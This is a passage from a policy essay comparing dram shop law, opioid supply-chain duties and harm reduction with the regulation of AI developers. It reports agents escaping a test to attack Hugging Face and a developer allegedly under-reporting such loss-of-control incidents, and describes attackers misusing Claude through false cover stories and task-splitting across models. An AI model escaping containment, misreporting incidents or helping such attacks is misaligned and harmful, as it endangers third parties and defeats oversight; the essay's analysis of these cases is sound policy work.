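A duty to notice warning signs could push companies to monitor all their users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of a chatbot's 10 million users are planning an attack, and that a detection system catches nine of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other users. It would flag about 10,000 innocent people, or more than 1,100 for each attacker it caught.

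Whether that is acceptable depends on how the chatbot or the company responds. If the chatbot declines one question or offers a crisis line, 10,000 mistakes do little harm, just as a bartender does little harm by refusing a drink to a sober man who slurs his words. If the company sends each name to the police, the same mistakes could be disastrous for the people reported. Human reviewers could remove many errors, but only by reading thousands of private conversations, and people who use illegal drugs or feel suicidal may then stop asking for help.

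The pharmacist cases suggest a narrower duty. In *Happel*, the pharmacy had to use the allergy record it already held, but it did not have to monitor its customers. Similarly, a chatbot could respond to what a user says in the current conversation without the company keeping a permanent file. This approach would miss a user whose warning signs are spread over many sessions, because detecting a pattern like the one in *Hooks* requires some memory.

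New Jersey's bill would generally make providers delete chat logs after two years. Winters and colleagues would also require officials to get a warrant before demanding the logs, but would let companies analyse conversations for users' safety. These limits would leave enough evidence for most lawsuits while stopping companies from using safety as an excuse to keep everything. They do not settle when a company should contact the police on its own initiative, which is the hardest question in the Florida cases.

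A company that fears lawsuits might instead refuse every question about drugs or self-harm, which could send users to worse sources.

### Five questions about seller liability

1. Does a customer's act trigger the harm? It does in every dram shop case and in the lawsuits over chatbot users' violence, although a chatbot may also have encouraged the act. If an agent hacks a booking system to carry out an innocent request, the customer is the equivalent of a sober man ordering lemonade, and a duty to watch customers would prevent nothing.

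2. Can the duty-holder see a warning sign? Nelson's question contained one. The signs in the Florida case are harder to assess, because they were spread over thousands of messages. The company that runs the chat service is usually best placed to see them.

3. Can the duty-holder refuse the customer or change the product? A deployer can block a subject or close an account, as a bar can stop serving. Retraining a model that keeps giving dangerous advice is a job for its developer.

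4. Is one failure survivable? The Texas lawsuits may have prevented crashes because other bars were still open and could learn from them. A first disaster large enough to bankrupt a frontier developer would leave less room for that, and Character.AI went bankrupt after far smaller harms.

5. Can blocked users go elsewhere? A drunk customer can walk to the next bar or drink at home, and Rammohan and colleagues found no evidence on how many do. Road deaths fell anyway, perhaps because a tired drunk often gives up after one refusal. Someone who has spent months planning an attack is less likely to.

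## Duties along the opioid supply chain

Dram shop law puts a duty on the last business to deal with the customer, while American drug law puts one on every business that handles a controlled drug, from the factory to the pharmacy. Each business must guard against diversion, the transfer of a legally made drug to illegal use. In theory, a drug goes through several checks, so one careless firm should not be enough to divert it, but with prescription opioids most of the checks failed at the same time.

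### The closed system

Keenan (2025), in *City of Huntington, West Virginia v. Amerisourcebergen Drug Corporation*, a federal appeals court ruling, describes the "closed" system that Congress created with the Controlled Substances Act. Every manufacturer, distributor, pharmacy and prescribing doctor must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Manufacturers and distributors may sell opioids only to others on the register. The main duties follow the tablet along the chain:

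- The DEA sets a yearly quota for how much oxycodone the country may produce, and divides it among the manufacturers.
- Manufacturers and distributors record their opioid sales and report them to a DEA database.
- A distributor vets each pharmacy before supplying it, then watches for suspicious orders, meaning orders that are unusually large, unusually frequent or far from the normal pattern. It has to report these to the DEA.
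- A doctor may prescribe only for a legitimate medical purpose, and a pharmacist may not knowingly fill a prescription that has none.

Distributors and local governments later disputed what a distributor must do with a suspicious order besides report it. The DEA had told distributors in 2007 not to ship suspicious orders. The West Virginia Mass Litigation Panel (2022), a group of state judges, held that the law had always required this, and that a distributor must hold the order until it has investigated and found diversion unlikely. Reporting an order without holding it does little good, because the tablets can be on sale before anyone at the DEA reads the report.

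### How the checks failed together

Heavy prescribing pushed up the quota that was meant to cap the supply, because the DEA estimated how much oxycodone patients needed partly from past sales and prescriptions. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2019 that the oxycodone quota rose by about 400% between 2002 and 2013, and that the DEA made no significant cut until 2017.

Distributors' own limits had the same weakness. AmerisourceBergen, now called Cencora, flagged a pharmacy's orders when they passed three times its monthly average over the previous four months. A pharmacy that had been buying 10,000 tablets a month could buy up to 30,000 without being flagged. If it then bought 29,000 a month for four months, its limit would rise to 87,000, even if the town it served had not grown.

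Staff also raised the limits by hand. Keenan cites an email in which an AmerisourceBergen employee warned pharmacies that they were close to their limits, so they could ask for higher ones and avoid "a bunch of orders" going to the DEA. Between 2007 and 2011, the company logged 775 orders above the limit from one pharmacy in Cabell County, West Virginia, and reported 16 of them as suspicious.

In the distributors' defence, the trial judge found that they had blocked every order they identified as suspicious, and the DEA had seen their monitoring programmes without objecting. But blocking every identified order is limited reassurance, because a company that keeps raising its order limits will identify very few as suspicious.

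Each firm could also accurately point to a licensed party further along the chain. Manufacturers sold to registered distributors, who supplied registered pharmacies, which filled prescriptions from registered doctors. The doctors relied on what manufacturers told them about the risk of addiction. In 2007 an affiliate of Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, pleaded guilty to marketing the drug with misleading claims about that risk.

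None of these firms could see the whole market. A pharmacy could split its orders between distributors, each of which saw only its own sales. The DEA's database contained everyone's sales, but Congress did not require the agency to share the totals with distributors until 2018. Cabell County's total should have worried anyone who saw it. The county has fewer than 100,000 people, and it received 127 million painkillers between 2006 and 2014, according to Bloomberg Law's *Opioid Distributors Must Face $2.5 Billion Suit After Ruling* (2025). That is more than 140 a year for every resident.

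### Who won in court

People who became addicted to opioids began suing the manufacturers around 2000. Lemann (2025), in *The Opioid Litigation’s Challenge for Tort Theory*, found that these individual plaintiffs all lost. Many had taken more than their doctor ordered or bought tablets illegally, so manufacturers could blame them for their own injuries.

State, county, city and tribal governments then sued, mainly for public nuisance. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, and governments can sue to stop and remedy it. Traditional examples are blocking a road and polluting a river. A county has not misused any drug, and it does not need to prove which tablet harmed which resident. It can ask for the cost of dealing with the whole problem, including the cost of treatment centres and ambulance crews.

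| Defendants | Place in the chain | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Purdue Pharma and its owners, the Sackler family | Manufacturer | $7.4bn settlement, which a bankruptcy judge approved in 2025 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Manufacturer | Up to $5bn in a national settlement; Oklahoma's top court threw out a separate $465m judgment in 2021 |
| McKesson, Cardinal Health and Cencora | Distributors | Up to $21bn over 18 years; a West Virginia trial win in 2022, which an appeals court overturned in 2025 |
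| CVS, Walgreens and Walmart | Pharmacies | About $13.8bn in settlements; an Ohio judgment of about $650m, which an appeals court cancelled in 2025 |

Purdue's case also shows how a firm can become judgment-proof. The Sackler family took about $11bn out of the company in the decade or so before it filed for bankruptcy in 2019. The US Supreme Court rejected an earlier settlement in 2024 because it would have protected the family from future lawsuits without the consent of everyone who might bring one. If the family had paid nothing, most of what Purdue owed the public would have gone unpaid.

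In the Ohio case, a jury sided with two counties against CVS, Walgreens and Walmart, and the judge ordered the companies to fund addiction treatment, first-responder training and other measures (Court News Ohio). The companies appealed, arguing that a state product liability law had replaced the older law of nuisance. Ohio's Supreme Court agreed in December 2024 that the statute had eliminated nuisance claims over the sale of products (ABA Journal's *Opioid suits can't be based on nuisance law in Ohio*). Legislators had added the words "any public nuisance claim" to the statute in 2007, according to Legal Newsline. On 31 January 2025 the federal appeals court cancelled the judgment and the accompanying order (Bloomberg Law's *CVS, Walgreens, Walmart Evade $650 Million Ohio Opioid Judgment* (2025)).

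So the counties lost on a point unrelated to how carefully the pharmacies had behaved. The law firm Dechert (2024) noted that the ruling rests mainly on the wording of Ohio's statute but may influence courts elsewhere.

Carrier Management (2025) reports that Huntington and Cabell County, West Virginia, stayed out of the national settlement in the hope of winning more. They lost at trial in 2022, but Judge Keenan and two colleagues on the Fourth Circuit overturned that result in October 2025. The judges held that the over-distribution of opioids can create a public nuisance under West Virginia law, and that a court can order companies to pay for repairing the damage as well as to stop causing it. The local governments are seeking $2.5bn. In March 2026 the two sides were still arguing about what the ruling required the trial court to do next, according to Mealey's *Parties Say Other Side In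 Public Nuisance Opioid Case Gets 4th Circuit Opinion Wrong* (2026).

The lawsuits' effect on deaths is hard to measure. Nearly every state joined the same settlements, so researchers have no good comparison group like the ones they used to study dram shop laws. Overdose deaths also depend heavily on fentanyl, and by the time these companies paid, their lawful sales had little to do with it.

### Objections to nuisance law

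In *The Current State Of Opioid Litigation*, Ausness lists what a government usually has to prove: a substantial interference with a public right, unreasonable conduct, the defendant's control over the cause, and a sufficiently direct link to the injury. Critics think claims against product makers fail most of these tests.

A public right belongs to everyone in common, such as the right to use a road. When Chicago sued gun makers, the Illinois Supreme Court suggested that the city was asserting each resident's private right not to be assaulted. The judges also worried that a win for Chicago would let cities sue brewers and distillers over drunk drivers. Opioid companies could similarly argue that addiction violates only private rights, since it injures people one at a time. Governments reply that an epidemic damages public health as a whole. That seems fair for Huntington and the rest of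 Cabell County, where more than one resident in ten was or had been addicted to opioids, but there is no obvious point at which many private injuries become a public one.

The other main difficulty is proving control. Rhode Island's Supreme Court rejected a claim against makers of lead paint because they no longer controlled the paint when it poisoned children. In an earlier case, Ohio's Supreme Court allowed a claim against gun makers, reasoning that they had controlled how they marketed and distributed the guns. Some courts also limit nuisance claims to the use of land. For that reason, one court dismissed a suit by Arkansas counties against sellers of cold medicines used to make methamphetamine.

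The defence lawyer Eric Alexander, whose commentary Holland & Knight (2025) summarised, points out that public nuisance is considered a poor fit for harm from products under the Restatement (Third) of Torts. Product liability has its own tests for a defect and its own defences, which a government can avoid by suing in nuisance. The strongest reply is that the individual plaintiffs lost, so without nuisance claims the companies would have paid very little for a harm they helped to cause. Lemann thinks every theory of liability has trouble explaining why the governments succeeded when the individuals did not. Making the industry pay fits the aim of lowering total costs, which Calabresi's approach shares, but by that reasoning the individuals should have won too. A theory based on personal fault explains why they lost but does not easily explain the governments' success.

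### Changing the tablet

A manufacturer can also change the drug itself, which no distributor or pharmacist can do. OxyContin releases oxycodone over about twelve hours. Users learned to crush the original tablet and snort or inject the powder, which delivered the whole dose at once. In August 2010 Purdue replaced that tablet with one that is hard to crush and turns to gel in water.

In *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (2018), the economists Alpert, Powell and Pacula compared states where OxyContin misuse had been common with states where it had been rare. Any effect of the abuse-deterrent tablet introduced in 2010 should have been larger in the first group. Misuse fell more in those states, but heroin deaths also rose more, starting almost immediately. An earlier version of the paper estimated that the new tablet could explain up to 80% of the growth in heroin deaths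 after 2010.

In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (2019), Evans, Lieber and Power found that opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010 and that heroin deaths began to climb the next month. The climb was steeper in places where heroin and prescription opioids had been easier to get. They estimated that every opioid death the reformulated tablet prevented was replaced by a heroin death, so the total did not fall.

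At about the same time, Florida was closing its "pill mills", clinics that sold opioid prescriptions to almost anyone, and Mexican heroin was becoming easier to buy. But two teams using different methods reached much the same answer, so displacement is hard to doubt. Powell and Pacula later found that overdose deaths grew faster after 2013 in the states most exposed to the reformulation, as fentanyl spread through the heroin market.

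These studies cover a product that its maker made safer only after fourteen years on sale, when many people already depended on it. They can't show what would have happened if the first tablets in 1996 had been hard to crush. Fewer people might have learned to inject OxyContin, and fewer would have needed a substitute. The evidence is therefore a strong warning about redesigning a product late, but it gives little reason to oppose doing so early.

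### Prescription databases

Someone who wants more opioids than one doctor will prescribe can visit several and fill each prescription at a different pharmacy. Every US state now has a database that lets doctors and pharmacists see what other doctors have prescribed to a patient.

At first, most states let doctors decide whether to check the state's database of patients' prescriptions. *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare* (Buchmueller and Carey, 2018) found that databases doctors were not required to check had no effect on misuse among people in Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older and disabled Americans. Where states required doctors to check, the share of patients getting opioids from five or more prescribers fell by 8%, and the share using five or more pharmacies fell by about 15%. The effect was larger in states that required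 a check in most cases than in states that required one only when the doctor was suspicious.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. A 2018 review by Fink and colleagues covered 17 studies and found only low-strength evidence that the databases reduced fatal overdoses. Three of the six studies that measured heroin overdoses found an increase. A database can stop a patient from collecting prescriptions without treating the addiction, and the new OxyContin tablet had the same problem.

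### Checking AI customers and watching for misuse

Several of these duties have a rough counterpart in AI.

| Duty for opioids | Counterpart for AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Vet each pharmacy | Developer or cloud host checks who is opening an account | False identities and resellers |
| Hold and report suspicious orders | Developer blocks and reports accounts that seem to be preparing a serious crime | Customers can split a task into harmless-looking parts |
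| Production quota | Limit on computing power for training | Training gets cheaper |
| Prescription database | Shared record of dangerous customers | Privacy, and mistakes that are hard to correct |
| Tablet that resists crushing | Model without dangerous training material | Users switch models or retrain this one |

Developers already do some of this voluntarily. Since 2025 OpenAI has asked some business customers for government identification before letting them use certain models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The attackers had told Claude that they worked for a cybersecurity company and had broken the operation into small tasks that looked innocent on their own. Anthropic detected the pattern, banned the accounts and warned the targets. A pharmacy that splits its orders uses a similar tactic,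 but in this case Anthropic, as the supplier, could still see all the tasks.

A developer can't see all of a customer's activity when the customer uses several suppliers. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt used a weaker model without safeguards to break a harmful task into parts, gave the difficult but harmless parts to a stronger model, and combined the answers. Together, the two models completed harmful tasks, such as writing hacking scripts, far more often than either did alone. The stronger model's developer might see nothing suspicious, like a distributor that supplies only a third of a pharmacy's tablets. A shared record among developers would help, but experience with prescription databases suggests that it would help little unless the law required developers to consult it. It also wouldn't cover a weaker model running on the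 customer's own computer.

A cloud host could notice from computing use that a customer it doesn't know is training a very large model. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify foreign customers and report certain large training runs. The rule was still unfinished a year later, when President Trump revoked one of the two orders behind it.

The distributors' failure suggests three lessons for such rules. A developer that compares an account's use only with that account's past use will miss a customer who increases use slowly, so some limits should depend on what the customer is asking for. Developers should also hold the requests they report, which is easier for an AI company than for a distributor because a hosted model can refuse a request within seconds. Staff who earn money from an account should not decide whether to raise its limit.

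Stricter checks also hurt legitimate customers. After the national settlement, some pharmacists complained that distributors' new limits left them unable to fill genuine prescriptions. An AI company that fears prosecution could similarly cut off security researchers, because much of their work involves hacking.

American law already imposes one narrow reporting duty on online companies, which must notify a national clearing house when they learn of apparent child sexual abuse material. They don't need to guess what the customer intends, because possessing the material is itself a crime. Extending the duty to weapons or hacking would mean reporting many more innocent people.

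The hardest failure for lawmakers to prevent will be the one where everyone relies on someone else. A developer can assume that the business using its model knows its customers, while that business assumes the model will refuse anything dangerous. Giving each of them a duty isn't enough by itself, since every opioid company had a duty too. The West Virginia judges' approach is better because it requires a distributor to investigate a suspicious order no matter how many licensed doctors wrote the prescriptions it would fill.

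### Leaving dangerous material out of training

The closest AI equivalent of a crush-resistant tablet is a model that never learned the dangerous material. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, an October 2026 article from The Next Web, reports that the Chinese developer removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training, and its score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid about a sixth of the improvement, and the released model was still far better at hacking than the one it replaced.

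This is probably harder for hacking than for some other subjects, because attackers and ordinary programmers need many of the same skills. Biology may be more promising. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained fairly small models on data filtered to remove text useful for making biological weapons. The filtering did not worsen the models' performance on unrelated tasks, and the models resisted 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them the missing knowledge. But they could still use dangerous information when it was supplied with the question, for instance by a search tool.

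Filtering training data is especially valuable for open-weight models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November. Customer checks and refusals do little once anyone can download and alter the model, but adding knowledge the model never learned takes more work than removing refusals.

OxyContin's history suggests that developers should still expect some displacement. Most people who want to hack a company are not addicted to a particular model, so they may give up more readily than an opioid user, but they can also switch to another with almost no effort. Purdue could stop shipping the old tablets, and users eventually ran out, but a developer can't withdraw an open-weight model it has already released. Leaving the material out therefore works best before the first capable version exists.

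### Florida's suit against OpenAI

State governments have started to use the legal theories of the opioid cases against AI developers. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts, which fall into five groups:

- **Unfair and deceptive practices (four counts).** Florida alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing that it was neither, and that it collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. Each wilful violation could cost up to $10,000.
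- **Negligence and gross negligence.** The company allegedly failed to take care in designing and testing the product, and failed to warn users.
- **Strict liability.** Florida treats ChatGPT as a product with a defective design and inadequate warnings.
- **Fraud.** This count concerns the claim that ChatGPT keeps teenagers "safe by default", and it names only the company.
- **Public nuisance.** Florida argues that all of this conduct together has harmed public health, through self-harm, violence, addiction and declining mental skills.

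The claims about advertising may be the easiest to prove, because they depend on what OpenAI told the public and what it knew. Misleading promotion was also central to the cases against Purdue. The design claim is harder to prove. Florida argues that OpenAI could have built a chatbot without the harmful features, but that alternative is much vaguer than a crush-resistant tablet. In separate suits over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that the company is not liable when criminals use factual information (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

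The nuisance count faces the same objection that defeated Chicago's claim, because suicide and addiction injure particular people. The objection about control is much weaker than it was for lead paint, because OpenAI runs ChatGPT on computers it controls and can quickly change the product if a judge orders it to.

OpenAI moved the case to federal court because Florida had cited a federal law on children's privacy (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). A federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). Two weeks later, the state asked for a temporary order that would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. The state argued that the defendants have "publicly endorsed" such a restriction, referring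 to Altman's support for slowing down (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026).

### California's nuisance claim

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after the company's agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* claims that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law, partly by misleading the public about its safeguards, and that its way of testing models is a public nuisance. The state wants court orders to end the unfair competition and the nuisance, the surrender of related profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the unfair competition law (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)).

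According to the state, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. This resembles the gap between AmerisourceBergen's 775 flagged orders and its 16 reports, although the duty to report suspicious orders is much clearer than any duty to publish a failed test.

Control and causation should be easier to prove in California's nuisance claim than in the opioid cases. An opioid distributor could blame the doctors, pharmacists and users who came after it in the supply chain. In California's case there was no customer, and OpenAI's own systems did the damage while OpenAI was running them.

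The public right is harder to establish because Hugging Face is one company and could bring its own lawsuit. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues that the testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet, and that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from unsafe experiments. This resembles the cheapest cost avoider argument, since one developer can secure its tests for far less than everyone else would spend defending against them. A judge would still have to accept that a widely shared risk is itself a nuisance, even for people whom no agent has attacked.

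California's courts have ruled both ways on similar claims. In a lead paint case, a trial judge ordered manufacturers to pay $1.15bn into a fund for cleaning up houses, but an appeals court later narrowed the order. In 2021 another trial judge rejected nuisance claims against several opioid manufacturers.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the state had singled out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Even if true, this is a poor defence, because a polluter can't excuse itself by pointing to other polluters. It is a better argument for legislation, since an order against OpenAI would not change its competitors' tests.

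### Five questions about supply-chain duties

1. Does a customer's act trigger the harm? Most opioid misuse begins with one, although a patient who follows the instructions can also become addicted. Customer checks and misuse monitoring address the AI counterpart. They would not have prevented the harm in California's case, which involved no customer.

2. Can the duty-holder see a warning sign? Distributors saw totals that no pharmacist could, and the DEA saw more than any distributor. The developer of a hosted model sees requests and a cloud host sees computing power, but neither sees what the customer is doing with another supplier.

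3. Can the duty-holder refuse the customer or change the product? A distributor can hold an order, and a manufacturer can redesign a tablet. The developer of a hosted model can do both jobs. For an open-weight model, it has to remove dangerous material before release.

4. Is one failure survivable? Opioid deaths mounted for years while regulators raised the quota, and the largest settlements came more than two decades after OxyContin went on sale. Lawmakers could at least still change the rules. A method that takes this long to work is no protection against a single catastrophic misuse of AI.

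5. Can blocked users go elsewhere? OxyContin users moved to heroin within weeks, and the substitute was deadlier. Criminals who lose access to one AI model may find another the same afternoon, unless its developer has left out the same material.

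## Harm reduction

Harm reduction covers measures that make an activity less harmful without requiring people to stop. For example, a clinic can give someone a clean needle without first asking them to give up heroin. The approach assumes that some people will continue the activity regardless of what the law requires or the manufacturer does. When Purdue made OxyContin harder to crush, many users switched to heroin.

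### Two justifications

One practical justification for harm reduction is that if a government can't enforce a ban, the people who ignore it still need protection, and the threat of arrest may keep them away from doctors. Portuguese legislators similarly began to accept around 2000 that criminal penalties would not help reduce drug use, according to *Non-medical cannabis use*.

The other justification for harm reduction is that reasonable people disagree about the activity. Some people think wine with dinner is an ordinary pleasure, and others think all drinking is wrong. A government can pay for night buses to get drinkers home safely without deciding who is right.

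Harm reduction is easiest to defend when most of the harm falls on people who chose the activity and would like to avoid getting hurt. Better policing would not weaken that justification, but it would weaken the argument that the activity can't be stopped. That argument is also rarely enough by itself. No country has stopped burglary, but nobody gives burglars less damaging tools, because householders never agreed to take the risk.

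### Who runs it and who pays

Makers of dangerous products seldom pay for harm reduction. Heroin traffickers, for example, cannot be billed for clean needles. In the United States, community activists began handing out naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, in the 1990s, often through needle exchanges. Some state and local health agencies later joined or supported them (Fischer, Asher and colleagues, 2025, *Effectiveness of naloxone distribution in community settings to reduce opioid overdose deaths*). A 2019 survey found ten times as many naloxone programmes as a decade earlier, but just 14 needle exchanges were distributing most of the naloxone.

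The cost therefore falls mainly on taxpayers, charities and drug users. Makers and sellers of legal opioids now contribute, many years late, through court settlements.

### Needle exchange

People who share needles can pass on HIV through the blood left inside. Needle exchanges take used needles and supply sterile ones, and many also offer testing or help finding treatment.

In 2005 Don Des Jarlais and colleagues estimated that new HIV infections among people who inject drugs in New York had fallen from about 3.6 per 100 people a year in the early 1990s to 0.8 around 2000. Over the same period, needles exchanged rose from about 250,000 to 3 million a year. The study had no comparison city, and fear of AIDS might also have made people more careful, so needle exchange may not explain the whole decline.

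A wider review, *The Cost-Effectiveness of HIV/STI Prevention in High-Income Countries with Concentrated Epidemic Settings*, reports that needle exchanges reduce HIV transmission safely and at a reasonable cost. The results for hepatitis C are less consistent. Australian researchers thought exchanges probably prevented many infections, while American exchanges seemed to have little effect. Hepatitis C spreads more easily through blood than HIV does, so even if an exchange prevents most needle sharing, the remaining sharing may be enough to spread the virus.

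### Naloxone

Opioids kill by slowing breathing. Naloxone displaces them from the brain receptors they act on, and breathing can restart within minutes. Someone else usually has to give it, because the person who has overdosed is unconscious.

Fischer and colleagues pooled 41 studies covering 10,328 uses of naloxone outside hospitals. Where the outcome was known, 98.3% of people survived when the programme had supplied naloxone to drug users, 95.0% when it had supplied families and other community members, and 92.4% when it had supplied police. Five later studies, from years when fentanyl was more common, gave similar results.

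These figures don't measure the share of people naloxone saved, because many would have survived without it and the studies had no untreated group. Many programmes also learned what had happened only if a participant came back, and typically about one in ten did. Still, doctors have long known that naloxone reverses overdoses. The disagreement is over what happens when a whole state makes it easier to get.

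#### Does it encourage riskier use?

Economists call it moral hazard when protection from a danger leads people to take more risks. Suppose that 1,000 people overdose in a year and 100 die. If naloxone saves a fifth of those who would have died, deaths fall to 80. Moral hazard would have to increase overdoses by 25%, to 1,250, to bring deaths back to 100.

Two studies in the same economics journal reached different conclusions about laws that widened access to naloxone. Both used the different dates on which US states passed these laws. *With a Little Help from My Friends* (Rees, Sabia and colleagues, 2019) used American death records from 1999 to 2014. It linked the laws to a 9–11% fall in opioid deaths and found no increase in recreational use of prescription painkillers. Doleac and Mukherjee (2022), in *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime*, found more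 opioid-related emergency visits, more theft and no measurable net fall in deaths.

Emergency visits can rise even if drug use doesn't become riskier, because people revived with naloxone may go to hospital when they would otherwise have died at home. This explanation accounts less well for the increase in theft.

Alexeev (2026), in *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)*, argues that the earlier study used the wrong dates for laws, search data whose origin can't be verified, and invalid statistical tests. After corrections, the analysis no longer showed a rise in emergency admissions. This removes much of the evidence for moral hazard, but it doesn't establish that the laws reduce deaths.

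*Systematic Evaluation of State Policy Interventions Targeting the US Opioid Epidemic, 2007-2018* found that deaths from heroin, synthetic opioids and cocaine rose after states passed naloxone laws, and also after they opened prescription databases or regulated pain clinics. Fentanyl was spreading in those years, and states with growing drug problems had more reason to pass all three kinds of law, so the naloxone laws may not have caused the rise. *Pharmacy Naloxone Standing Order and Community Opioid Fatality Rates Over Time* studied rules that let pharmacists supply naloxone without an individual prescription. It supports wider access and, like some other research, rejects the moral hazard argument that naloxone encourages riskier drug use.

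Experts interviewed for *Expert views on state-level naloxone access laws* expected laws that work through pharmacies to reduce deaths only modestly. Customers may be ashamed to ask for naloxone or unable to pay for it, and community programmes are more likely to reach the people in most danger.

American overdose deaths fell from about 110,000 in the year to June 2023 to about 72,000 in the year to August 2025. The FDA had approved naloxone for sale without a prescription in March 2023, but Midgette and Reuter (2026), in *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses*, doubt that this explains much of the fall. An early study found that only about 9% of pharmacies stocked it. Among ambulance calls involving naloxone, the share in which someone had given it before the ambulance arrived rose only from about 16% to 20%. Changes in the illegal drug supply may have mattered more.

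Naloxone clearly saves individual lives, and the evidence that it encourages riskier drug use is weak. The number of deaths that access laws prevent is less certain, because a law can't ensure that someone with naloxone is present at an overdose.

### Supervised consumption sites

A supervised consumption site lets people take their own drugs while trained staff watch and step in if they overdose. Canadian sites responded to more than 60,000 overdoses between 2017 and 2024 without a reported death on the premises (Garipy, Prowse and colleagues, 2025, *Supervised consumption sites and population-level overdose mortality*).

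An effect on deaths in the surrounding population is harder to find. The review found six studies, all Canadian. The two with proper comparison groups, in British Columbia and Ontario, detected no overall effect, although the Ontario study found fewer deaths in London and Thunder Bay. The British Columbia study left out the Vancouver neighbourhood with the most overdose deaths because nowhere else was similar enough to compare with it.

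Studies of smaller areas gave more hopeful but weaker results. After sites opened in Edmonton, deaths fell by about six a month, while Lethbridge and Red Deer showed no clear change. In Toronto, overdose deaths within 500 metres of a site fell by 67% between the summers of 2017 and 2019. Further away they fell by 24%, which could have been chance. In a 2026 correction, Garipy and colleagues added that the Toronto researchers had also linked living near a site to fewer deaths after adjusting for neighbourhood differences, and that the link grew stronger from 2018 to 2019.

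Very little drug use happens at supervised consumption sites. In Ontario, they cover less than 1% of the occasions on which people risk an overdose. If those occasions are about as dangerous as the rest, even perfect sites would directly prevent less than 1% of overdose deaths, an effect researchers could easily miss. Most people who die of an overdose take the drugs alone at home, and many now smoke them, which few sites allow.

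### Portugal's decriminalisation

In July 2001 Portugal stopped treating possession of small amounts of drugs as a crime, though selling drugs remained illegal. People caught with up to about ten days' supply must appear before a "dissuasion commission", which can refer them for treatment or impose other measures. The government expanded treatment and harm reduction at the same time. DPMP's *Was decriminalisation effective in Portugal* (2024), a summary from an Australian university research group, reports that the number of people in drug treatment rose from 23,654 in 1998 to 38,532 in 2008.

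A 2009 Cato Institute report by Glenn Greenwald called Portugal's drug reform a "resounding success", while Manuel Pinto Coelho, who runs abstinence-based treatment there, called it a disaster. *A resounding success or a disastrous failure* (Hughes and Stevens, 2012) found that both men had picked convenient years and surveys. Greenwald compared nearly 400 drug-related deaths in 1999 with 290 in 2006, while Pinto Coelho pointed to a 45% rise between 2006 and 2007.

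Both counted people who tested positive for drugs after death, whatever had killed them. Portugal had begun testing many more bodies, which probably explains most of the later rise. Deaths that doctors attributed to drugs fell after 2001 and rose only slightly later in the decade. Hughes and Stevens think the expanded services are a more likely cause than the change in the criminal law, although the new law may have made people less afraid to use those services.

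Portugal has since become stricter. *20 years of Portuguese drug policy* describes a 2008 Supreme Court ruling that made it a crime again to hold more than ten days' supply for personal use, and reports that punishment of users increased over the following decade.

### Oregon's decriminalisation

Oregon decriminalised possession of small amounts of all drugs in February 2021. The law also moved money into treatment, but services did not grow fast enough to meet the need. Overdose deaths rose sharply, and the state made possession a crime again from September 2024.

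Spencer (2022), in *Does decriminalization cause more drug overdose deaths*, compared Oregon with a weighted mix of other states and attributed 181 extra overdose deaths in 2021, a rise of 23%, to Oregon's drug decriminalization law. But fentanyl came to dominate Oregon's drug market in the same half-year that the law took effect, later than in most of the country. Zoorob, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Drug Decriminalization, Fentanyl, and Fatal Overdoses in Oregon*, adjusted for this using the share of drugs seized by police that contained fentanyl. The law's apparent effect then disappeared, though the range of plausible results for 2021 and 2022 was wide, from 289 fewer deaths to 117 more.

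In *Did Drug Decriminalization Increase Overdoses*, Hall, Hansen and Matsuzawa (2026) argue that adjusting for fentanyl's share of drug seizures may hide part of the law's effect. Suppose police seize 100 batches of drugs, 20 of them containing fentanyl. If they then make fewer arrests and seize 50 fewer batches of other drugs, fentanyl's share doubles to 40%, even though there is no more fentanyl on the streets. Using other measures of fentanyl, Hall and colleagues still found that deaths rose. They estimate about 1,186 extra deaths in Oregon from 2021 to 2023 and 1,895 in Washington State, where a court ruling had briefly decriminalised possession.

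City Journal's *No, Seriously, Decriminalizing Drugs Kills People* reports no similar increase in California, Nevada or Idaho, which counts against the idea that fentanyl's arrival in the West fully explains the increase. But Scientific American reports that Washington's overdoses rose even faster after it restored criminal penalties, and a co-author of the 2024 study argues that the rise should have slowed if decriminalisation had been the cause.

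The dispute remains open because the law took effect in Oregon at almost the same time as fentanyl arrived. Oregon's experience is still a warning against removing penalties before treatment is ready. Portugal's good results came with a large expansion of services, so they are weak evidence for changing the criminal law alone.

### Chatbots and people who will act anyway

A chatbot faces a similar choice when someone asks whether two drugs are safe together. The case for giving a careful answer has three premises:

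1. Many people who ask will take the drugs whatever the chatbot does.
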